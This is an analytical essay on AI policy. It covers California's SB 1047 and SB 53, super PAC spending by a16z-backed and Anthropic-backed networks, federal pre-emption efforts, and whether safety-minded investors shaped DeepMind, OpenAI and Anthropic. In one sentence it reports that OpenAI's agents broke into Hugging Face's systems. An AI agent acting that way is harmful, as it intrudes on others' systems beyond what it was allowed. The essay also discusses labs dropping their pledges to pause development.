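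Public opinion probably did not push Governor Newsom towards his veto. Opponents published a poll with a loaded question, and the two sides then agreed on neutral wording, which found 62% in favour of the bill and 25% against. Transformer cited polls showing 77% support. But few voters had probably studied the bill or would remember the veto at the next election, so it carried little political risk.

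a16z may have made the veto easier without causing it. The firm helped turn a technical state bill into a national dispute, and prominent Democrats gave Newsom cover within his own party. Had a16z stayed silent, Google, Meta and OpenAI would still have opposed the bill, but they would have found it harder to present their case as a defence of small developers.

### SB 53 and the bills that followed

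After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to draft a framework for regulating the largest models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Li, a researcher whose company had a16z's money, was one of the group's leaders and so helped prepare the next safety law. The group recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of incidents. Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

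| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, with reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish and follow it |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No general ban |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
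| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Under SB 1047, a lab that spent $1 billion on computing for a model would have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, the limit is $1 million. SB 53 requires labs to state what they will do and penalizes them for departing from it, but it largely lets them decide what the plan contains. Its revenue test of $500 million a year also addresses a16z's complaint about start-ups, since a young company can spend heavily on training long before it reaches that revenue.

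Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as compliant with California's, and Meta spoke well of the law after he signed it. a16z opposed SB 53 much more quietly than it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised the provisions for start-ups but objected that California was still regulating how companies develop AI. By then the firm was putting more effort into a federal law that would override state rules.

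Hendrycks argued in 2024 that California should act because a future president could cancel the federal order on safety testing. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Until SB 53 took effect a year later, no American law required a frontier lab to have a safety plan, and the labs' safety commitments were voluntary.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, suggested after the veto that its supporters split it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. SB 53 covered the last two, but lawmakers removed its audit requirement a few weeks before it passed. Two other bills dealt with outside checks. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify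 AI developers. As first written, SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused, which was closer to the reduced liability Midha wanted than anything in SB 1047.

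## Political spending on national AI policy since 2025

Before Newsom signed SB 53, a16z had turned to Congress. A federal law can bar states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject, which is called pre-emption. One such law could undo what California's legislators had spent two years negotiating. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, held talks with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and in August 2025 a political network called Leading the Future began work. The network is centred on a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give money to candidates.

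### Leading the Future

Within the network, American Mission supports Republicans and Think Big supports Democrats. A related non-profit, Build American AI, advertises on policy and does not have to name its donors. Moore (2025) noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that the design copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which a16z also funded. Josh Vlasto, who co-runs Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman, and Lehane had helped to launch it. The method is to announce a very large sum, spend some of it against a few opponents and support allies in both parties. The threat of such spending may also influence how other legislators vote.

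Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave Leading the Future a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Other backers included the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity and Ron Conway, the investor whom supporters of SB 1047 partly blamed for its veto. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Leading the Future received less than half of the a16z founders' political money, most of which went to Republicans.

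*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the network announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network spent at least $54 million on the elections and had just over $20 million left. These amounts total about $75 million, which is what a16z, its founders and the Brockmans gave. The $140 million probably also included pledges that never arrived and money for the non-profit.

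Leading the Future opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and its spokesman told Reuters it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". A weak national law that overrode stronger state laws would satisfy both aims, so it is unclear from these statements how much regulation the group would accept.

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that super PACs in the network were hiding payments by sending them through shell companies. Super PACs must report whom they pay, but a report that names only a shell company conceals who did the work. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, puts the sum that went through new Delaware corporations at more than $30 million. It is for the commission to decide whether this broke the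 law.

In June The Midas Project connected a set of fake social media accounts to Build American AI. One of them, @JonathanDoomer, posed as a critic of AI while posting pro-China messages and memes that encouraged violence against the technology. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part of their strategy", a statement that does not deny the connection. Readers who took the account for a real critic would have thought worse of people who worry about AI. Nobody has shown that a16z's partners knew about the accounts.

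### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network spent most heavily against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the largest AI developers. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary in effect decides the election. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him, and Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher in the June primary. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million of spending by the two networks in primaries across the country, two-fifths of it on this race.

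Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so the result was not clearly a victory for a16z's money. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. The defeat may still have worked as a warning, because state legislators considering a similar bill would notice the $8 million whatever had caused the loss. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, accused the network of trying to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Bores thought the attacks had drawn more attention to the issue.

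Some of the network's advertisements did not mention AI, including one for the congressional candidate Chris Gober, whom American Mission supported (Texas Tribune, 2026). This suggests that the group did not think its AI policy was popular.

### The general election

After the primaries, the AI groups largely withdrew from close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

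South Carolina was the main exception. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each.

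In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. The side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of them. Most of the money on the losing side came from one crypto campaign, which spent more than $64 million on a Senate race in Ohio, so the count is a poor guide to how the AI groups did.

These defeats don't prove that AI money drives voters away, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and Republicans faced the same national swing with or without an AI group's support. But two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

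### Public First and Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It too has an arm for each party and a related non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and had given at least $40 million by October. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to groups that oppose regulation (WYSU, 2026). Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own.

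The non-profit could not spend Anthropic's gift on elections, under a condition Anthropic set. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the gift as restricted to policy education. The restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because a non-profit with $40 million for policy work can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
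|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Congress should override them with one national standard | Congress should not override them without adequate federal safeguards |
| Largest known donors | a16z and its founders, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million, not for elections |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 backed, 41 elected | 17 backed, 10 elected |
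| The Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The election figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First reported its own spending total. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. If the totals are right, the side that wants more regulation outspent a16z's side on the elections.

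Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers clearly applies to Anthropic, which could gain from rules that burden its competitors. Molly White told WYSU that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic's interests are mixed, though, because Public First defends the right of states to regulate, while a lab that sells in every state would find one national rulebook cheaper to follow.

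### What money for likely winners can show

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races, but a group can reach that rate without changing a single vote. White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which industry groups give fairly small sums to near-certain winners to earn goodwill and improve their own record. Her example is Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that endorsed 39 candidates in 2024. Forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning, and another five at least 75%. Suppose that the 27 had a 95% chance on average, the five had 80% and the other seven had 50%. With no help from anyone, the expected number of winners would be

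27 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.80 + 7 × 0.50 ≈ 33,

or 85% of the 39. Leading the Future backed different people in a different year, but its win rate is just as uninformative unless one knows the odds each candidate started with.

According to a New York Times analysis quoted by Common Dreams, the two networks had spent $52.6 million in safe seats, meaning seats unlikely to change party. This spending may still affect which Democrat or Republican holds a seat, because primaries in safe seats can be fiercely contested, as the one in which Bores ran was. A gift to an incumbent who faces no serious opponent affects neither who holds the seat nor which party does.

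What such a gift might buy is a hearing, and the evidence for that would lie in what members of Congress do later. The early signs are mixed:

- The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.
- Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million of support, wants "federal guardrails".
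- Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000, says that federal law should preserve American competitiveness, which is close to the network's own position.
- Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat whom the network endorsed, has proposed federal security standards for AI agents.

Panetta's view is weak evidence of influence, because the network had good reason to choose candidates who already agreed with it. A fair test would compare votes on a disputed AI bill between members the network supported and similar members it did not. Most of the useful votes have not happened yet, since the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

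Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so opponents can block a bill if they keep 41 of the 44 Republicans. The network had announced in September that it would spend $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in states including Louisiana, Mississippi and South Dakota. Keeping three or four senators loyal could help a16z more than winning a dozen House seats.

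### The push for pre-emption

A federal law overriding state AI laws would also need 60 votes in the Senate, which makes it harder for a16z to get those laws overridden. Supporters of pre-emption have made five main attempts since mid-2025.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
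| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A proposal to Congress |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | A draft, which the commission opened to public comment |
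| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest AI developers | One of its two main sponsors is rewriting it |

Almost no senator was willing to defend the moratorium when the Senate voted on it, eight weeks before Leading the Future was announced. Trump then acted without Congress. His order set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

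The order may still have had an effect. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's broad 2024 AI law in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version based on notices to consumers. Butler's group complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law over their own doubts.

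The network probably had little influence on the order. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the new super PAC had annoyed the White House. Any influence from a16z more likely came through its direct access to officials. The network's non-profit did lobby for the White House's framework after its release, as Common Dreams noted.

The FRONTIER Act has come closest to a bargain between the two sides. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Developers would have to report incidents and accept independent audits, according to Crowell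 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a stronger power than any in SB 53.

Obernolte wrote federal duties much heavier than a16z has usually accepted. In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Leading the Future, which wanted this pre-emption clause, had spent about $259,000 in support of Obernolte.

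On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones but not weaker ones. For example, if federal law gave labs 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could still require a report within five, which the original clause would prevent. Labs operating nationally would then still face different rules in different states, which the industry wanted to avoid. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

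The case for one national standard can rest on conflicts between state laws rather than on accelerationism. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the personal data needed to do so. He argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most. The association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

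Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but that a three-year bar on state action was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Amodei has called pre-emption "too blunt". In early December 2026, no federal statute overrode the states' AI safety laws. Any statute the new Congress passes will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

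### Venture investors in government

When Trump issued his executive order, the White House had hired several people from venture capital, including Sriram Krishnan from a16z and David Sacks, a co-founder of Craft Ventures. The order directed Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft the pre-emption law that the White House would recommend to Congress. Scott Kupor, who had been a16z's managing partner, became director of the Office of Personnel Management in July 2025, but that agency manages the federal workforce and has little say over AI safety.

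Sacks kept an interest in Craft while he advised the president, and the White House gave him written waivers from the conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules require an official who might profit from a decision to sell the asset, stay out of the decision or obtain a waiver. They do not cover beliefs, so an official who opposed state AI laws out of conviction could still act on that view after selling every share.

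It is difficult to show that these appointments changed policy. Trump revoked his predecessor's safety order at once, and he seems to have picked advisers who shared his aims. Sacks was also never part of a16z. The appointments do allow a firm to give its views on a draft rule to former colleagues, which matters most for details that never reach a vote.

### Whether OpenAI followed its investors

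OpenAI's policy chief took part in early talks about Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became one of the group's largest donors, but the company later distanced itself from it. Brockman described the gift as personal, and in 2025 he wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Many OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

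The Brockmans had been expected to give Leading the Future another $25 million in early 2026. In June Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here". Ten days earlier OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it. The New York Times made Brockman's decision public at the end of September. By then a group of employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future.

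In September OpenAI called for mandatory federal safety rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance suspects that some industry leaders only "want to pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. OpenAI had reasons to change its tone, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July and it was preparing to go public.

OpenAI and a16z are also closer on policy than they first appear. Both can support a single federal law, as OpenAI's request to Newsom over SB 53 suggested, and they would disagree mainly about how strict it should be. A lab that wanted strict rules could show it by backing audits and a government power to halt a model, even if states kept their own laws.

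Brockman's reversal is a clearer case, because he stopped giving in response to his own staff even though a16z, the network's largest backer, had a stake in OpenAI. In his message he called the super PAC a distraction but did not say its aims were wrong, so his views may not have changed. His original gift doesn't show that a16z led him to give, either. He is a founder with a large financial interest in OpenAI, and light regulation would benefit him whoever else owned shares.

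Thrive, Sequoia and Khosla Ventures also own parts of OpenAI, but press reports do not name them among the large donors to Leading the Future. This adds to the evidence that a16z spends on politics partly out of conviction. a16z also has a commercial reason to give more than these firms, because it has stakes in many AI start-ups and had already tried the same method with cryptocurrency.

Two of the network's best-known donors have stepped back. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself in mid-October and said through a spokesman that he would not give again. a16z is not known to have done the same, and Leading the Future intends to spend in the 2028 elections, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

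## Whether safety-motivated investors make a lab more cautious

Safety-motivated investors fund a lab partly to make AI development more careful, and will accept a lower return if necessary. Anthropic, which gave at least $40 million to a16z's political opponents, got its first funding from such investors, who feared what AI might do. If accelerationist owners can make a lab less careful, these investors should be able to make one more careful. They have tried with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each time they invested early, when a few million dollars still mattered, and larger investors later outweighed them.

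### DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Founders Fund supplied about £1.4 million of its first £2 million, and Luke Nosek, then a partner at the fund, joined the board. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested soon afterwards and joined the board too. He believed that advanced AI might destroy humanity and wanted the researchers to take the danger seriously. Elon Musk invested about $5 million, according to his biographer, and said in 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not for the return.

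A techno-optimist firm and two worried investors owned parts of DeepMind when it was young, with no public sign that they argued over how to run it. Tallinn had little persuading to do, since Legg already considered AI the greatest risk of the century, so it is hard to credit any investor with the lab's interest in safety.

The investors' influence ended in January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. Nosek and Musk had reportedly tried to arrange a rival offer but could not match Google's. Before selling, the founders made Google agree to an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use. They could ask for this because Google was paying mostly for them and their staff. Google never named the board's members, and in 2021 it rejected DeepMind's request for more independence. In 2025 it dropped its own promise not to build AI for weapons.

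### OpenAI and the seat that came with a grant

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, took a more formal route at OpenAI. When OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed a larger grant of $30 million over three years for general use, with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

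Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research, early analysis of policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy would consider renewing the grant if OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or if Open Philanthropy's own involvement was tangibly helping. Outsiders can't easily judge whether either condition was met. People close to the grant recall that Karnofsky kept safety on the board's agenda and urged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on it, but they do not point to any case where his vote changed the board's decision.

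Karnofsky's vote also came to count for less as the board grew. When OpenAI announced Musk's departure from the board in early 2018, it listed four directors, so Karnofsky had a quarter of the votes. The tax filing for 2020 lists eight, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion, 33 times the grant.

The most direct test came when a senior scientist who later helped to start Anthropic, along with other researchers, asked the board to push Sam Altman out. They failed and left, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky was probably still a director. Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 that he shared a house with Dario Amodei and was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela, both of whom later co-founded Anthropic. How he responded to the complaint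 is not public, but the researchers failed even though a safety-motivated funder was probably on the board.

Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in autumn 2021 because his wife was helping to build a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September, although Open Philanthropy does not seem to have had any right to choose his successor. Her vote to dismiss Altman in 2023 was the closest Open Philanthropy's grant came to having a lasting effect, but the dismissal lasted only five days. In 2024 she and fellow former director Tasha McCauley wrote that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice" without regulation, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reported.

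OpenAI may have gained more from the arrangement than its funder did. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued that the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, which instead gained the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His reading is plausible, since OpenAI's backers had announced pledges of $1 billion and the lab was competing for researchers, some of whom cared about safety. Open Philanthropy wanted a leading lab to lend legitimacy to research on AI risk, and both things could have happened.

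### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so its funders did not need a board seat to argue for it. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the non-profit Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Dario Amodei said he expected to concentrate on research for the time being. Luke Muehlhauser, who handled AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, when the trust that appoints some of the directors chose the software executive Jay Kreps. For some time Anthropic was the kind of lab its first investors wanted, one that studied the safety of large models by building them.

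Anthropic's second funding round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Anthropic said Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round and that his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. Bankman-Fried, the biggest safety-motivated investor in any of these labs, gave heavily to effective altruist causes and said he was worried about AI. Amodei later told an interviewer that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him shares without votes, so Bankman-Fried had no formal say in the company.

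An investor's concern about safety does not pass to whoever buys its shares. FTX collapsed that November, and its shares in Anthropic passed to a bankruptcy estate with a legal duty to get as much as possible for FTX's creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at about 8% and the 2024 sale of roughly two-thirds of it at $884 million. The estate sold the rest later that year. The largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund.

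Ordinary money followed, in much larger amounts. The figures for the later rounds below come mainly from Augment and from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

| Date | Sum | Who led or supplied it | Known for wanting caution on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Yes |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Yes, by his own account |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | No |
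| From 2023 | About $18 billion in all | Amazon | No |
| From 2023 | About $33 billion in all | Google | No |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | No |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC and Coatue, with Founders Fund among the co-leads | No |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | No |

Some of Amazon's and Google's money is also included in the later rounds, so adding up the rows would count it twice. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total fundraising before its listing at $141 billion. The first two rounds raised $704 million, or 0.5% of that.

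Later investors talked about different things. In the announcement of the May 2026 round, which GIC (2026) reproduced, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter spoke of Anthropic's chance to "capture the enormous opportunity ahead". Companies choose such quotations for publicity, so they are weak evidence of what Gerstner asked for in private. But they suggest that, by 2026, Anthropic no longer needed its investors to sound worried.

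### Who owns Anthropic now

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), which cut the stakes to about 14.4% and 13.2%. Tallinn and Schmidt still own shares, Asianet Newsable reported, but less than the 5% that would have required the prospectus to name them.

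Amazon could increase its stake by converting notes into shares, but only while that stake stays at or below 12%. If Amazon could convert them all, it would own 23.6%. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that a contract also caps Google's stake. These limits and the lack of general voting rights protected the founders' control more than anything the first investors are known to have obtained. The founders won these terms by bargaining with companies that badly wanted to invest.

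Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and are also among its main suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Lina Khan, who examined these partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, though she was talking about competition, not safety.

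The February round made Founders Fund and Tallinn co-investors again, twelve years after Google bought out their stakes in DeepMind. The techno-optimist firm bought into Anthropic, the lab best known for caution, knowing that the founders and a trust would control it. A committed accelerationist would have had a reason to stay away. Founders Fund either did not see Anthropic's caution as a serious threat to its profits or thought that caution was good for business.

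Anthropic's founders, who have promised to give 80% of their personal holdings to charity, are the people most likely to use the company's shares for safety in the future. Some of that money may fund AI safety research outside the company, which would not require a board seat or a vote.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's conduct is the best test of whether its origins made it more cautious. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became more dangerous than the safeguards could handle, and to wait until the safeguards were adequate. No other leading lab had promised this, and people who argued that Anthropic was different usually cited the policy as evidence.

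Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on public goals for safety work and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. It also lists stronger precautions that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt but does not promise to take alone.

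The company said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less than it had expected in 2023. It also said that one company could not manage some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from a hostile state's spies. Its main reason was that if a careful lab stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while its rivals were racing ahead. He denied that commercial pressure had caused the change. Karnofsky, who had represented the safety-motivated funder at OpenAI nine years earlier, had joined Anthropic in 2025 and worked on the revision, and he defended it too.

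Critics replied that Anthropic had kept the promise only until it might have required a sacrifice. The leading labs are usually within months of one another, so a pledge that applies only to a lab with a large lead will seldom apply. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never trigger an alarm. Anthropic's reasoning also resembles Marc Andreessen's argument against American restraint, except that the rivals are other labs instead of China.

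Press reports do not name any investor who asked for the change. The timing is weak evidence of investor pressure. Anthropic made the change twelve days after closing its $30 billion round, but it raised money in September, February and May, so almost any date that year would have fallen within weeks or months of a large round. Founders who expected to raise another $65 billion had an obvious reason to avoid a rule that might stop their work, and they could have made the change without any investor asking.

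Critics would probably have blamed a16z if a lab it owned had dropped such a pledge days after taking $30 billion. By the same standard, Anthropic's founders, Tallinn and the trustees deserve no benefit of the doubt, and the change weakened the lab's safety posture. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones. Two labs with very different early backers therefore gave themselves similar exceptions within a year. This suggests that competition between labs influenced the changes more than either set of investors' beliefs did.

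Anthropic did accept a cost in the same week by refusing to compromise in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use. Investors had good financial reasons to want a deal, so the refusal is evidence that its founders' convictions still influenced its decisions. It does not show that safety-motivated shareholders were responsible, because by then they held only a small fraction of the shares.

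Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 suggests that safety-motivated investors don't necessarily make a lab more cautious. Tallinn funded the company to study safety, but Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Many people who worry about AI consider this the most dangerous step of all, because humans might lose track of what the systems are doing. A founder who shares that worry can still conclude that it is better to get there first.

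### Whether the money sped up the race

Some people who share these investors' fears think the investors made matters worse by funding more competitors. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 largely because he did not trust Google with DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders. Musk started xAI in 2023 and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, both with safety among their stated reasons. Each new lab hired researchers, bought chips and added to the competitive pressure on the others.

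An episode from 2022 supports this argument. That summer, Anthropic held back a working chatbot, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI's leaders reportedly heard rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic and hurried ChatGPT out in November. If the reports are right, holding back did not slow OpenAI, and Anthropic's existence helped start the race it had hoped to avoid. But OpenAI had other reasons to launch, and would probably have released a chatbot within a year anyway.

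Defenders reply that the labs would have found other money. Tallinn has described his approach as pushing aside investors who do not care about safety. A careful lab at the frontier can also study the newest models and set an example. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic published its first, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. When Amodei called for a slower pace in 2026, he was harder to ignore because he ran one of the leading companies.

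These two replies weaken each other. Let q be the chance that a lab would not have existed without its first funder. Let S be the amount by which a more careful lab lowers the risk of catastrophe, and R the amount by which one more competitor raises it. The funder's effect on the risk, by bringing the lab into being, is a reduction of

q × (S − R).

If other investors would have provided the money anyway, q is close to zero and the funder did little good or harm. If its money was essential, the funder can claim credit for Anthropic's safety research, but it is also responsible for ChatGPT's hurried release and whatever followed from it. Whether the money helped depends on S and R, which nobody has measured. For Anthropic, q was probably substantial in 2021 and 2022, when few investors would put hundreds of millions of dollars into a new lab with no product. It would have been close to zero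 after ChatGPT, when almost any team with Anthropic's record could have raised money.

A board seat could make an existing lab more careful even if q were zero. Open Philanthropy relied on this at OpenAI, which had other sources of money. It also said it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, so the 2023 failure doesn't prove that the grant was a mistake. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that some people think OpenAI did more harm than good by speeding up AI, and he agrees that, all else equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

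Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, but he told Semafor in 2023 that investing in AI labs had not given him the influence he hoped for. That March he had signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign it.

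## How investors responded to safety disputes at xAI and Mistral

a16z led Mistral's second funding round in December 2023 and bought shares in xAI the following year. If accelerationist owners make labs less careful, it should show at these two. Both have since faced complaints about safety, and the order of events helps to show whether a16z's arrival changed anything.

### xAI's safety record

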